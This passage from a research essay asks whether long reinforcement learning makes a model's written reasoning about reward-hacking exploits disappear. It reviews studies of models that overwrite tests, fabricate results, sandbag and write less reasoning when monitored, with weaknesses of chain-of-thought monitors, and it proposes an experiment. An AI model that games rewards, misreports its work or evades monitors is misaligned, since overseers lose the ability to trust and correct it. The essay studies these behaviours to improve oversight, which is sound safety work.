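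These facts fit together if the onsets reflect how common each ability was, not when it first appeared. At step 40, a single attempt could contain the exploit while hacking was still rare overall. In the trace from that step, the model also described the always-equal class as a legitimate way to match the expected result. Beigi and colleagues score exploit reasoning by whether the model explains how a wrong program gets accepted, so that trace would have scored low. In this example, the model wrote the exploit before it recognised it as one. At step 80, it was unsure whether the trick "truly counts", and it didn't say that the program failed to solve the problem until step 140.

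The averages changed in the same direction. On a fixed set of hacks, the model reasoned as if the solution were correct 82% of the time at step 40, 53% at step 80 and 14% at step 200. At the same steps, it admitted that the output was wrong 11%, 34% and 74% of the time. Because the hacks stayed the same, the trend reflects a change in how the model judged them and can't be explained by later hacks being more blatant. For the same reason, the percentages don't measure how often the model verbalized its own exploits.

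About 32.7% of the exploit mechanisms that the model identified under direct questioning were missing from its traces. That gap is not evidence of compression, because the model was not asked about exploits during training and had no particular reason to describe how the tests might fail while solving a problem. To support compression, the gap would have to widen while the exploit rate stayed level, but that rate was still rising towards its ceiling of 65% in the last sixty steps of the run.

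The researchers also changed the reward partway through training. At about step 180, when the model hacked in 40% of attempts, they copied it and blocked two of the three exploits. Sixty steps later, 49–61% of attempts used the exploit that still worked, depending on which one it was, and that exploit accounted for 85–91% of all hacks. The model's ability to describe the remaining exploit under questioning rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of that exploit did. Beigi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to look for whatever gap the reward left open. A simpler explanation is also possible. The model had already trained with all three exploits available, and if it was already using each of them occasionally, ordinary reinforcement could have strengthened the remaining one without any search.

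In another copy of the model, a reward based on the complete tests cut hacking from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the model could still explain hacks about as well as before. After 80 steps, the researchers restored the faulty reward, and sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. This doesn't show whether the model had stored a reflex or remembered a strategy, since either would come back quickly.

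A further experiment suggests that the hacking was not purely automatic and that the model used some internal assessment when it hacked, whether or not it wrote that assessment down. The researchers found directions in the model's activations that corresponded to its answers about correctness, tests and mechanisms. Removing these directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding problems fell only from 61% to 59%. The intervention changed more than hacking, since it also reduced partly correct programs that passed the faulty tests and increased ordinary failures.

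### Exploits that began without exploit reasoning

The always-equal example suggests that a model can use an exploit before understanding it. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, found something similar on a larger set of exploits. Its researchers used programming problems with 26 kinds of planted exploit, such as passing a checker by tampering with it. They trained GPT-OSS-20b on example exploits with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and tested it on kinds of exploit it had not trained on.

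The researchers wanted to predict exploits while they were still rare. They wrote the start of a trace in which the model began to consider the exploit, then let the model continue. They measured how often an exploit followed and how likely the model was to write that opening by itself, and combined the two to estimate how often it would reason its way to the exploit unaided. At the first checkpoint, the model exploited the problem 18.6% of the time when given 100 words of reasoning toward the exploit, compared with about 0.03% without any prewritten reasoning.

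The estimate nevertheless fell far short of the real exploit rate early in training, by a factor of about 100,000 at the first checkpoint. The researchers looked at the exploits that the model had actually produced and found out why:

| Checkpoint | Overall exploit rate | Exploits examined | Traces with no exploit-related word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 4 | 75% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 56 | 62.5% |
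| 44 | 6.6% | 192 | 16.7% |

Most early exploits followed traces that contained no exploit-related words. The model reasoned about the problem and happened to write code that exploited the checker. Explicit reasoning about exploits came later in training, and it moved earlier in the trace. The first exploit-related word typically appeared 74% of the way through the trace at checkpoint 15 and 41% of the way through at checkpoint 44. The compression hypothesis assumes the opposite order, with explicit reasoning first.

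The researchers looked for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass", so a trace that described the mechanism in neutral language would count as silent. Four exploits are too few to support a percentage. The count ends at checkpoint 44, but the exploit rate reached 61% at checkpoint 228, so the table would not show whether the reasoning later became unnecessary and disappeared. The training examples may also have taught the model to talk about exploits in a way that outcome reward would not.

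To produce natural openings, the researchers fine-tuned another copy of GPT-OSS-20b on exploits with no reasoning, so that it learned to go straight from problem to exploit. When they then let it reason, it still exploited about 34% of the problems, and its reasoning generally stated that it intended to. The training never involved a trace, so it had little effect on how the model wrote one. Outcome reward does act on traces, so this result cannot settle what a long reinforcement learning run would do, but it shows that a model can learn to exploit directly and still state its intent when it reasons.

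### Training beyond saturation

Models often learn an exploit within a small part of a run, so researchers can observe what happens afterward. *Steering RL Training* describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that trained on LeetCode programming problems and could replace the function that tested its answer. At first it did so in 0.09% of attempts. After 80 to 100 steps, hacks outnumbered correct answers, and at the end of 200 steps the model hacked in about 79% of evaluation attempts. In another 14%, it gave a correct answer and replaced the test function anyway, which gained it nothing. This looks like a habit in the everyday sense. However, the researchers had turned off the model's thinking mode, so it learned the exploit without a separate reasoning trace that training could compress.

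Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, saw an even faster rise. Their 9-billion-parameter model played Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A file that the model was told not to open contained the target. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The researchers analysed checkpoints up to update 150, about 140 updates after the exploit became universal. They used the checkpoints to study the model's internal activations, so these runs illustrate how much training can follow saturation but are not evidence about traces.

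The starting model considerably affects how quickly cheating emerges. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on a version of the game with editable tests, and only two learned to cheat. They then took models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on example solutions, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. Several began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one reached a cheating rate of more than 96% in the final evaluation. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

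*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) extended its runs on easy coding problems from 400 to 800 steps, well past the point where the exploit stopped spreading, and found that hack rates and coding performance barely changed. This fits the argument that outcome reward changes a model little once the exploit has saturated, although the result covers exploit rates and not traces.

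Saturation isn't always stable. When Golechha and colleagues trained for a long time, the reward in several runs collapsed to nearly zero, and the model then learned to hack again, more robustly. They show this for Olmo-32B and have no explanation for it. A commenter compared it to grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly learns a general rule after much more training. If the comparison holds, the hacks in the second rise would rely on different internal computations from those in the first. Traces from such a run would be useful to read because the model would learn to hack twice, the second time with an exploit it had already practised.

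The runs that recorded traces fit the five courses only loosely, because none of the researchers measured how much the trained model's exploit rate fell without its trace.

| Run | What happened to the trace | Closest course | Where the record ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues: Olmo-7B and GPT-OSS, combined version | Mentions of hacking rose with hacking | Reasoning stays needed, or vestigial reasoning | After hacking became common |
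| Golechha and colleagues: Olmo with a KL penalty | The model attempted the problem honestly in the trace while hacking spread | Silent from the start, because of pressure on the trace | After hacking became common |
| Yan and Hewitt: faulty reward | Few traces revealed the exploit, and some shrank to a phrase | Silent from the start | When the reward converged, after 120 to 800 steps |
| Beigi and colleagues: Qwen-14B | Admissions that hacks were wrong became more common | Reasoning stays needed, or vestigial reasoning | About when hacking neared its ceiling |
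| EleutherAI: supervised training | Exploit-related words went from rare to common | None of the five | At checkpoint 44, before most of the rise in exploits |

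## What developers have seen in large training runs

Runs in which researchers recorded both exploits and reasoning traces mostly used small or medium-sized models, a few known exploits and fairly short training. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable at a given time) train on many more tasks, and their models find loopholes that nobody planted. These companies' observations are therefore more realistic, but they are uncontrolled. A company that sees its models' traces change can rarely afford to repeat the run without the suspected cause, and it usually changes many things between releases.

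### Exploits stated openly

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early example in 2025. While a reasoning model trained on programming tasks, they had another language model read its reasoning traces. This monitor caught the model exploiting the tests, because the model often stated its plan openly in the traces. The researchers also found that penalizing a model for what its trace reveals can teach it to hide its intent while continuing to exploit the tests.

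Their result shows that a model can still describe an exploit in its trace after a large run has begun to reinforce that exploit. However, we can't tell from reading traces whether such plans were leftovers, as the vestigial-reasoning essay guesses.

Finished models also explain many of their exploits in their chains of thought. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step tasks such as searching server logs or speeding up a program. The tasks could be done honestly but also offered shortcuts, such as a metadata file containing the answers. Fixed rules identified exploits from logs of each model's commands and file accesses. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Among models that exposed their reasoning traces, 72% of exploiting episodes included an explicit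 rationale.

In one episode, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to build a machine-learning pipeline in five steps. It read the script that would check its work and noticed that the script never loaded the trained model. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file. In its trace, the model described this as prioritizing a valid submission because time was short. It never admitted to cheating, but the trace still counts as stating the exploit.

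The 72% describes models at a single point, after training. The other 28% could be exploits that the models once reasoned about and now carry out silently, or exploits that they never wrote about. The figure also pools all the models that expose traces, so models that exploit more often count for more. Many of these exploits require the model to explore files and adapt to what it finds, so they are unlikely to be reflexive.

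Another of Thaman's results suggests that the exploits weren't automatic. When a harder version of each task required more honest work but left the same shortcuts available, the exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. A reflex triggered only by the presence of a shortcut should have occurred equally often in both versions. The models may have weighed the effort, or they may have tried to solve the task honestly and turned to the shortcut when they got stuck.

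### Reasoning about graders in o3's training

If reinforcement compresses the reasoning behind exploits, mentions of graders in reasoning traces should become rarer as training proceeds. OpenAI studied metagaming over part of o3's training. Metagaming is reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, such as how a hidden grader will score an answer or whether someone is monitoring the model's actions.

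The researchers tested checkpoints from a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve o3's capabilities and came before any safety training. Some of the test scenarios came from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. The share of traces in which the model recognised these scenarios as tests of alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on alignment scenarios. The share stayed at zero on difficult engineering tasks. Metagaming in the broader sense, which includes reasoning about rewards and hidden tests, rose on both kinds of task.

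Longer reasoning does not seem to explain why the model mentioned graders more often. In a scenario called Log Falsification, metagaming rose steadily while the number of reasoning tokens per attempt stayed about the same. The researchers also tested whether the model had become better at telling tests from real use by asking it to sort transcripts into the two kinds, and it did not improve significantly during this stretch. The model seems instead to have raised the subject more readily.

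The reasoning also responded to incentives. In Sandbagging QA, the model reads that it is being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment. During training, the model came to mention being evaluated much more often, but not in a second version, where scoring below the threshold would block deployment. If the model had been writing these mentions out of habit, they should have increased in both versions.

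The model also used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often over time, increasingly to refer to graders or overseers outside the story. The researchers noticed this only through extensive manual review. This is another weakness of keyword searches, which could show a falling verbalization rate when the model had only changed its terms.

These results are evidence against the idea that long reinforcement learning removes reasoning about graders in general. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model stops reasoning through an exploit it has practised. The rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low across all training environments, so the model had no common exploit that thousands of rewards could have taught it to use with less reasoning.

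### The drop before deployment

OpenAI also compared the late checkpoint from this stretch with the o3 model it deployed. The table gives the share of attempts that contained metagaming.

| Scenario | Misbehaviour it tests for | Late in capabilities training | Deployed o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | Falsifying recorded values to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Impossible Coding Task | Claiming to have finished a task that cannot be done | 62.1% | 58.3% |
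| Sandbagging QA | Answering badly on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In Log Falsification, almost all of the reasoning about graders disappeared, but so did almost all of the misbehaviour. The model took misaligned actions in 95.2% of attempts at the late checkpoint and in 0.7% after deployment. The loss of reasoning is therefore weak evidence of compression, since there was almost no misbehaviour left to write about.

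Safety training also came between the two measurements. The researchers can't yet tell whether it improved the model's reasons or only taught the model not to state them. If the model did learn not to state them, safety training is a more likely cause than repetition, because successful exploits were rare even before that training began.

The other two scenarios don't fit compression either. Metagaming hardly changed in Impossible Coding Task. In Sandbagging QA it more than doubled, while misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. If models generally stopped writing out familiar reasoning, metagaming should have fallen in all three scenarios. The mixed results look more like the effect of safety training that changed behavior in only some situations.

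The researchers saw reasoning about rewards increase when they gave safety-trained models further capabilities training, although they have not studied this in depth. They also point out that models may not need to write down their metagaming, in which case it could disappear from reasoning traces that remain informative about other behaviour.

### A test with a hint about the reward

A companion post, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, describes a much simpler test from the same work. The model has to output a number, and a hint in the prompt conflicts with the direct instructions by indicating that an odd number will earn more reward. The gaming rate is how often the model follows the hint. The post compares an early checkpoint from capabilities training, a late one and OpenAI's released o3 model.

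The late checkpoint consistently gamed more often than the early one across different wordings of the instructions. It also followed the hint when the field was called "score" or "grade" instead of "reward", but ignored it when the field had a name like "cost" or "loss", so it was responding to what the field meant. It still sometimes gamed when told that following the hint would be misaligned, or when warned that a human would review the reasoning behind any violation. In those cases, the model often argued in its reasoning that the warning was a bluff.

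In one version of the test, the researchers made the exploit much harder to use by writing the hint in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. By the end of capabilities training, the model would decode the whole program in its reasoning and then follow the hint. Decoding it mostly means keeping a running total of plus and minus signs, where each total stands for a letter. Tsilivis and colleagues taught small models to keep similar totals without writing them out, but only through special training. The o3 checkpoint probably had little or no such training, so in this version the exploit very likely depended on the written reasoning.

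The late checkpoint also wrote very long traces about what the environment really required, whereas compression predicts shorter ones. But this was a test, not part of training, so the model had not repeatedly earned reward for this exploit.

The released o3 gamed less than the late checkpoint. In the discussion under the post, participants attributed this to safety training and debated how much of the tendency it had removed rather than masked. One participant expected that o3 often refrains because it recognises a test, since its traces contain long, explicit discussions of this, but had not yet checked by resampling the traces. If so, the released model still writes out the reasoning behind its better behaviour.

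### Monitorability during reinforcement learning

The most direct published evidence on how long runs affect traces comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which introduces a suite of 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it used a hint or hacked a reward. The score is

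$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

where TPR is the share of cases with the property that the monitor catches, and TNR is the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% of hacks and clears 80% of honest attempts scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

The researchers tracked this score over two of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs. It rose in the early steps and then changed little, so they concluded that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not materially degrade monitorability. They also warned that they had studied only two runs and that much larger ones might behave differently. They worried that monitorability could degrade through limits on reasoning length, a tendency to avoid lines of reasoning that lead to low reward, and random drift.

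An average over many environments could hide the disappearance of reasoning about a single exploit. Suppose the score is a plain average over 24 environments, and in one of them the model has practised an exploit until its traces no longer mention it. If the score there falls from 0.72 to zero, the average falls by only 0.03. The flat curves are therefore evidence against a general loss of information from traces, but they can't rule out that particular exploits have become reflexive.

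OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had done something sketchy. The monitor made better predictions when it could read the model's reasoning before its reply to the follow-up, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly at first. A short or silent trace can therefore leave out something the model can still report. A follow-up question might recover how a compressed exploit works, but it would not show that the model had deliberated about it the first time, since the model could be reconstructing an explanation from its own answer.

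OpenAI has since released datasets and code from the suite and included results for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in the models' system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. These results help compare finished models, but they can't show how one model's traces changed as it practised an exploit.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, reports that the model is clearly harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its traces. It adds that these findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring.

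But the decline also appears in ordinary tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a monitor reading only the trace did worse on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for longer traces. Most of the overall gap came from Astra writing shorter traces that left out or weakened the evidence, including more that were empty or nearly empty. OpenAI concludes that Astra seems less inclined to verbalize its reasoning and has less need to. Compression would lead to this result, but so can pressure on the trace or reasoning that was never written out.

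Among the ordinary tests, Impossible Coding Tasks comes closest to reward hacking. On this test, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol at short trace lengths, even when the researchers compared traces of equal length, but longer traces mostly closed the gap. Much of the difference at short lengths came from the monitor's threshold for calling a trace suspicious. Some of the rest came from wording, since Astra's traces tended to describe the workaround as ordinary code modularization, while Sol's more often explicitly described bypassing the constraint. Astra's traces may still have described what the program did, but they gave the monitor less reason to flag them.

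Astra can also do much more than Sol without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute measured how difficult competition mathematics problems can be before a model's success rate without such reasoning falls to 50%, expressing difficulty as a length of time. The result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, although the institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI found a similar increase on tasks that require an immediate numerical answer, where the model can't move its reasoning into the rest of the response.

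This makes it more plausible that a frontier model could carry out an exploit reflexively. But a model that can solve a 30-minute mathematics problem silently can probably also work out many test exploits silently on its first attempt, leaving no written reasoning to compress.

In one experiment in the system card, the researchers gave Astra difficult hacking exercises and told it to attack a decoy service planted outside the assigned target, because it rarely attacked the decoy unprompted. When the prompt did not mention monitoring, a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning traces caught every successful attack. When the researchers told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking it to evade the monitor, it wrote far less reasoning and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. At the highest reasoning settings, some successful attacks had no reasoning tokens, only tool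 calls.

In those attacks, Astra evidently did not need the trace. The traces it wrote when nobody mentioned a monitor may have been partly unnecessary too. But the published detection rates cover only successful attacks, so they don't show how much less often Astra succeeded when it wrote little or nothing, which is what trace dependence measures. The tool calls may also have partly substituted for the trace, because each call returns a result that stays in the model's context, and the model can build on it as it would on a written note. A monitor that was also given the actions caught every attack.

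Exploits that need long reasoning gave a different result. The researchers asked Astra to solve mathematics problems secretly while it did a programming job, and to hide each answer in its code. Astra could solve the problems, which took it between 1,000 and 32,000 output tokens, but a monitor that saw both the trace and the actions always detected the work. OpenAI takes this as a sign that Astra can't conceal complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Astra therefore seems unlikely to use the kind of exploit in the earlier table that relies on a plan written in a private code, at least on problems this long.

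Although Astra's traces were shorter, written metagaming rose slightly over its training, with differences between datasets, as it had for Sol. In simulated coding work inside OpenAI, 9.6% of Astra's attempts showed awareness of being evaluated, compared with 2.8% of Sol's.

The cause of the decline is unclear. Most published monitorability results compare two finished models, which differ in much more than how often they practised exploits. Size may matter, since OpenAI's 2025 work found that a small model that reasons at length is easier to monitor than a large model of similar ability that reasons briefly. Architecture may also matter. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a looped transformer, which can run text through the same layers more than once. Extra passes would let the model compute more before it writes each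 token, even if repeated reward had not compressed its reasoning. The experts who told Fortune they were alarmed mainly worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. They did not say that looping had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

The system card reports one measure of Astra that was tracked during reinforcement learning. This is controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about the form or content of its trace, such as avoiding certain words. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. Astra's controllability rose markedly during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models, and the rise correlated with Astra's growing ability to work without a trace.

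OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause the rise in controllability, and fairly confident that its training put no significant direct pressure on the traces. Indirect pressure remains a possible cause, such as a limit on length or the kind of KL penalty that made Olmo's traces quieter. Reinforcement learning may also have taught Astra to do more in each forward pass on all its tasks, which would make it easier to carry out exploits without reasoning about them in the trace, even exploits it had never practised. OpenAI is still investigating the cause and whether future training runs can reverse the change.

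## The experiment that would test the hypothesis

No one so far has tracked an exploit from when a model first reasons it out in writing through long practice. Yan and Hewitt trained each hacking model alongside a matched control, but they stopped when the reward converged, and their models didn't need to work out the exploits. Turpin and colleagues' models stated their exploits mainly because fine-tuning had taught them to. The AISI checkpoints span more than a thousand steps, but *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* tested only a few of them, on a nudge unrelated to the exploits the models had practised.

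A direct test needs an exploit that the model can at first use only by reasoning in writing. Training has to continue long after the exploit rate stops rising. The researcher also has to measure the verbalization rate and trace dependence at every checkpoint, because either can change without the other.

### Hard exploits and familiar exploits

The best evidence on when models write out their reasoning comes from experiments that vary how hard a hint is to use. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini models difficult science questions with hints pointing to an answer. Dhoot, who replicated the work in 2026, reports that these models often followed simple hints without saying so. Hints that needed a calculation barely raised the rate at which they chose the hinted answer, and when the models did follow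 such hints, the calculation appeared in the trace. Emmons and colleagues conclude that a trace is informative when the model needs it to compute something, and may be a rationalization when it doesn't.

Dhoot found the same pattern in 11 models from six families. With simple hints, the share of answers that silently followed the hint was 3 to 38 percentage points above the no-hint baseline, depending on the model. With complex hints, it was at most 5 points above the baseline.

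METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) is a larger study of the same question. It used 131 clues and mathematics questions that the models could not solve. Of 21,272 attempts where the model could not interpret the clue without a reasoning trace, only three had traces that plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. But the researchers had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and METR notes that this prompt may have made the models mention the clues more often.

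A model can need its trace to solve a task and still leave out of it something that influenced the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models a hard thyroid diagnosis task and kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of the right answer without a trace. In the main model they tested, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, but the traces almost never gave it as a reason. The same could be true of an exploit. A model might need a long trace to write a plausible program but no trace to add `sys.exit(0)` to it. The test should therefore measure whether the model needs the trace for the exploit, separately from whether it needs it for the task.

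None of these experiments trained models to follow the hints, so they show how difficulty affects the trace when the exploit is new. Wang and colleagues did train a model on hints of different difficulty. Their larger monitor caught 65% of the exploits when the prompt stated the answer, 90% when the model needed one step of arithmetic, and 96% when it needed three. But the model learned the harder versions more slowly, so at any given step it had practised the easy exploit more than the harder ones. If the trace doesn't mention the easy exploit, the cause could be either its ease or the extra practice.

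To separate the effect of practice from that of difficulty, an experiment has to compare equally difficult exploits that the model has practised for different lengths of time. The underlying questions should also be equally hard. Anthropic reports that its models' traces were on average less faithful on harder questions, so hard questions may reduce disclosure while hard hints may increase it.

### Errors in the verbalization rate

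A language model can judge whether the exploit appears explicitly in a trace, but researchers need to check its judgments against human labels. Bürger and colleagues' judge classified each patient attribute as absent from the trace, repeated without being used, or used in the reasoning. The "repeated" category matters because models often restate the whole prompt before they start reasoning. The researchers labelled 498 cases by hand and agreed with the judge on 93% to 95% of them.

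An error rate of that size matters most when the verbalization rate is near zero, as compression predicts it will be. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of the traces that don't state the exploit will give a verbalization rate of 5% when the true rate is zero, so a researcher should read the last few flagged traces. The judge's errors can also change during training if the model's wording does, as it did when o3 began to write about "watchers" and "scoreboards". The hand-labelled sample should therefore come from early, middle and late checkpoints, and the people labelling it should not know which checkpoint each trace came from.

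Another error comes from answers that only look like exploits. If the prompt leaks an answer, the model may give that answer because it solved the problem. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, derive limits on how far this can distort the result. Let $p_1$ be the rate of exploit-like answers when the gap is open, $p_0$ the rate when it is closed, and $v$ the share of exploit-like answers, with the gap open, whose traces state the exploit. The share $r_c$ among answers that the gap actually caused then satisfies

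$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{v+R-1}{R}\right) \le r_c \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{v}{R}\right), \qquad R = \frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

With $p_1 = 0.8$, $p_0 = 0.2$ and $v = 0.6$, $R$ is 0.75, and the true share could be anywhere from 47% to 80%. More data will not narrow that range. If $p_0$ is zero, both limits equal $v$, so the simplest solution is to use an exploit whose output almost never occurs by accident.

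### Errors in trace dependence

Bürger and colleagues obtained answers without a trace by starting the response with "The final answer is:" and reading the probabilities of the possible answers. A model trained to reason first may do badly on this test simply because the format is unfamiliar, as the loan model probably did. A plain hint that states the answer can help estimate this effect, because the model doesn't need a trace to copy a number. If its use of the plain hint falls by 8 points when it has to answer immediately, about 8 points of the fall on the harder exploit probably come from the format too.

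Wang and colleagues' truncation method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning trace at several lengths and forces the model to answer at each cut (five times per cut in the mathematics experiments). It plots the average reward of these answers against the length of trace kept, and the score is the area under this curve. Wang and colleagues flag an attempt as hacking if its score exceeds the model's average score before training. A test of compression should plot the exploit rate instead of the reward, because a model that learns to solve a problem faster also earns its reward earlier in the trace.

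The area under the curve can be nearly the same for a model that states its plan early and a model that doesn't need the plan. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model exploits the problem 5% of the time before it states the plan in its trace and 95% of the time afterward. If it states the plan 40% of the way through, the area is 0.59. If it states the plan 5% of the way through, the area is about 0.90, close to the 0.95 of a model that doesn't need it. This could easily happen in practice, since exploit-related words moved earlier in the trace during EleutherAI's supervised training. The curve therefore needs a cut at zero, where the model has written nothing.

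The TRACE threshold has problems too. If the starting model already uses the exploit sometimes, its average score is higher and the method catches fewer exploits. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs without a loophole, the score also fell during GRPO training, so a threshold set at step 0 may be out of date by step 800. The method cannot work on a model that has stopped writing traces.

### Activation monitors

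An activation monitor uses the model's activations instead of its text, so it can detect an exploit that the trace doesn't mention. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on different mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking examples. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into a small number of active features, and then a simple classifier on those features. The classifier gives each token a probability of hacking, and the monitor averages these probabilities over the trace. On models trained on some hacking examples, the monitor's classifications matched GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.96.

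If exploit reasoning moves out of the text, the activation signal should persist and might begin earlier in the trace. But the timing also depends on the model. The signal was strongest early in the trace in Llama and late in Qwen, at every trace length that Wilhelm and colleagues tried, so only a change in timing between checkpoints of the same model would be informative.

The labels are another weakness. Wilhelm and colleagues trained the classifier to distinguish the activations of a model fine-tuned on hacking from those of a model fine-tuned on ordinary examples, so it may detect which training a model received, whether or not the model is about to hack on this attempt. For a long run, researchers would do better to train the classifier on exploiting and honest attempts from the same checkpoint, and they would have to retrain it as the model's activations changed. Even then, a signal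 at the first token would show only that the model had information about the exploit, which could come from either a stored habit or silent reasoning.

### The devaluation test

Psychologists who study animal learning test for habits by changing the value of a reward. For example, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then lets it eat until it no longer wants the food. If the rat still presses the lever, the pressing is a habit rather than a goal-directed action. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) describes this procedure, called outcome devaluation, as the common way to tell the two apart, because they look the same. It adds that some recent theories attribute habits to repetition itself, which is close to the idea behind the compression hypothesis.

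*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes a version for machines, in which the experimenter sets the reward to zero or tells the agent that the outcome is worthless. The experimenter would learn little from setting the reward to zero for a language model trained on outcome reward. The model doesn't see its reward when it answers, so a frozen checkpoint would behave as before. If training continued and every attempt earned zero, GRPO would have no differences in reward to learn from, and the exploit would persist whatever had produced it. If honest answers still earned reward, the experimenter would be measuring how quickly training can replace the exploit, as Beigi and colleagues did when they changed the evaluator. A better test is to tell the model that the exploit no longer earns reward, for example by saying in the prompt that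 a new grader ignores the leaked answer.

A habit in this sense is different from a reflexive exploit. Suppose a model uses an exploit in 90% of attempts with a trace and 88% without, and both rates fall to 10% when the prompt says that the exploit no longer earns reward. The exploit is reflexive but also goal-directed, since it still depends on the expected reward. Another model might need a long trace to decode a leaked answer, and still write out the decoding when the prompt says that it earns no reward. That would be a habit but not a reflexive exploit. Devaluation can therefore help show whether an exploit is goal-directed, which trace dependence does not.

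The wording of the prompt can distort the results of this test. Khalifa and colleagues trained models with an extra sentence in the prompt: "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly." The models cheated in nearly all attempts with the sentence and almost never without it. An exploit can therefore disappear because the prompt changed, even if the exploit is still worth using. A fair test needs a control sentence of similar length that mentions the grader but leaves the exploit worth using, and it should count only the difference between the two conditions. The model also has to treat the added sentence as true, and the late o3 checkpoint often argued that warnings in its prompt were a bluff.

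### A protocol

The exploit should be too hard to use without reasoning at first, but possible to internalize with practice. One of Dhoot's hint types is a good candidate. The prompt contains a note telling the reader to start with 3 and repeat a rule three times: multiply by 83, add 15, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. This gives 70, then 5, then 42. In the experiment, the checker would accept the final number instead of the correct answer to the question. There are 97 possible results, so the model would rarely give the accepted number by accident.

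If the multiplier and the added number never change, the three rounds are equivalent to a single round that multiplies by 69 and adds 29. Starting from 3, this gives 3 × 69 + 29 = 236, which leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 97. With enough practice, a model could learn this shortcut or memorize the results for all 97 starting numbers. Using new constants in each problem would rule out both and provide a harder exploit for comparison.

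GPT-OSS-120B and Olmo 3 32B would be reasonable models to use, because they could decode almost none of the complex hints without a reasoning trace in Dhoot's tests, and both learned other exploits in the AISI runs.

The experiment could then run as follows:

1. **Matching.** Choose a second exploit, from a different type of hint, that the starting model solves at least 95% of the time with a trace and almost never without one. Call the exploits A and B, and swap their roles in half of the runs.
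2. **Training.** Use 256 attempts per step. A quarter of the problems contain exploit A, a quarter are reserved for B, and the rest are ordinary problems. The gap for A is open from step 0 and the gap for B from step 600. Training continues to step 1,400.
3. **Costs.** Train with and without a penalty that grows with trace length, and with a KL weight of 0 or 0.02. This gives four conditions. With six random seeds each, there are 24 runs.
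4. **Control runs.** Train six more models with both gaps closed throughout, to measure how far the traces become less informative without any exploit to practise.
5. **Checkpoints.** Save the model every two steps from the opening of each gap until the exploit rate levels off, and every 50 steps after that.
6. **Measurements.** At each checkpoint, use problems that the model hasn't trained on to measure both exploits' verbalization rates, their rates with no trace, their TRACE curves and their response to devaluation.

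Exploit B controls for time. By step 800, hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning may have made all of the model's traces shorter or vaguer, as happened to Jia and colleagues' model even though it had never practised following hints. If that is why traces stop mentioning A, they should also omit B, which is new. If the reason is practice with A, they should still mention B. Continuing to step 1,400 then shows whether traces also stop mentioning B once the model has had as much practice with it.

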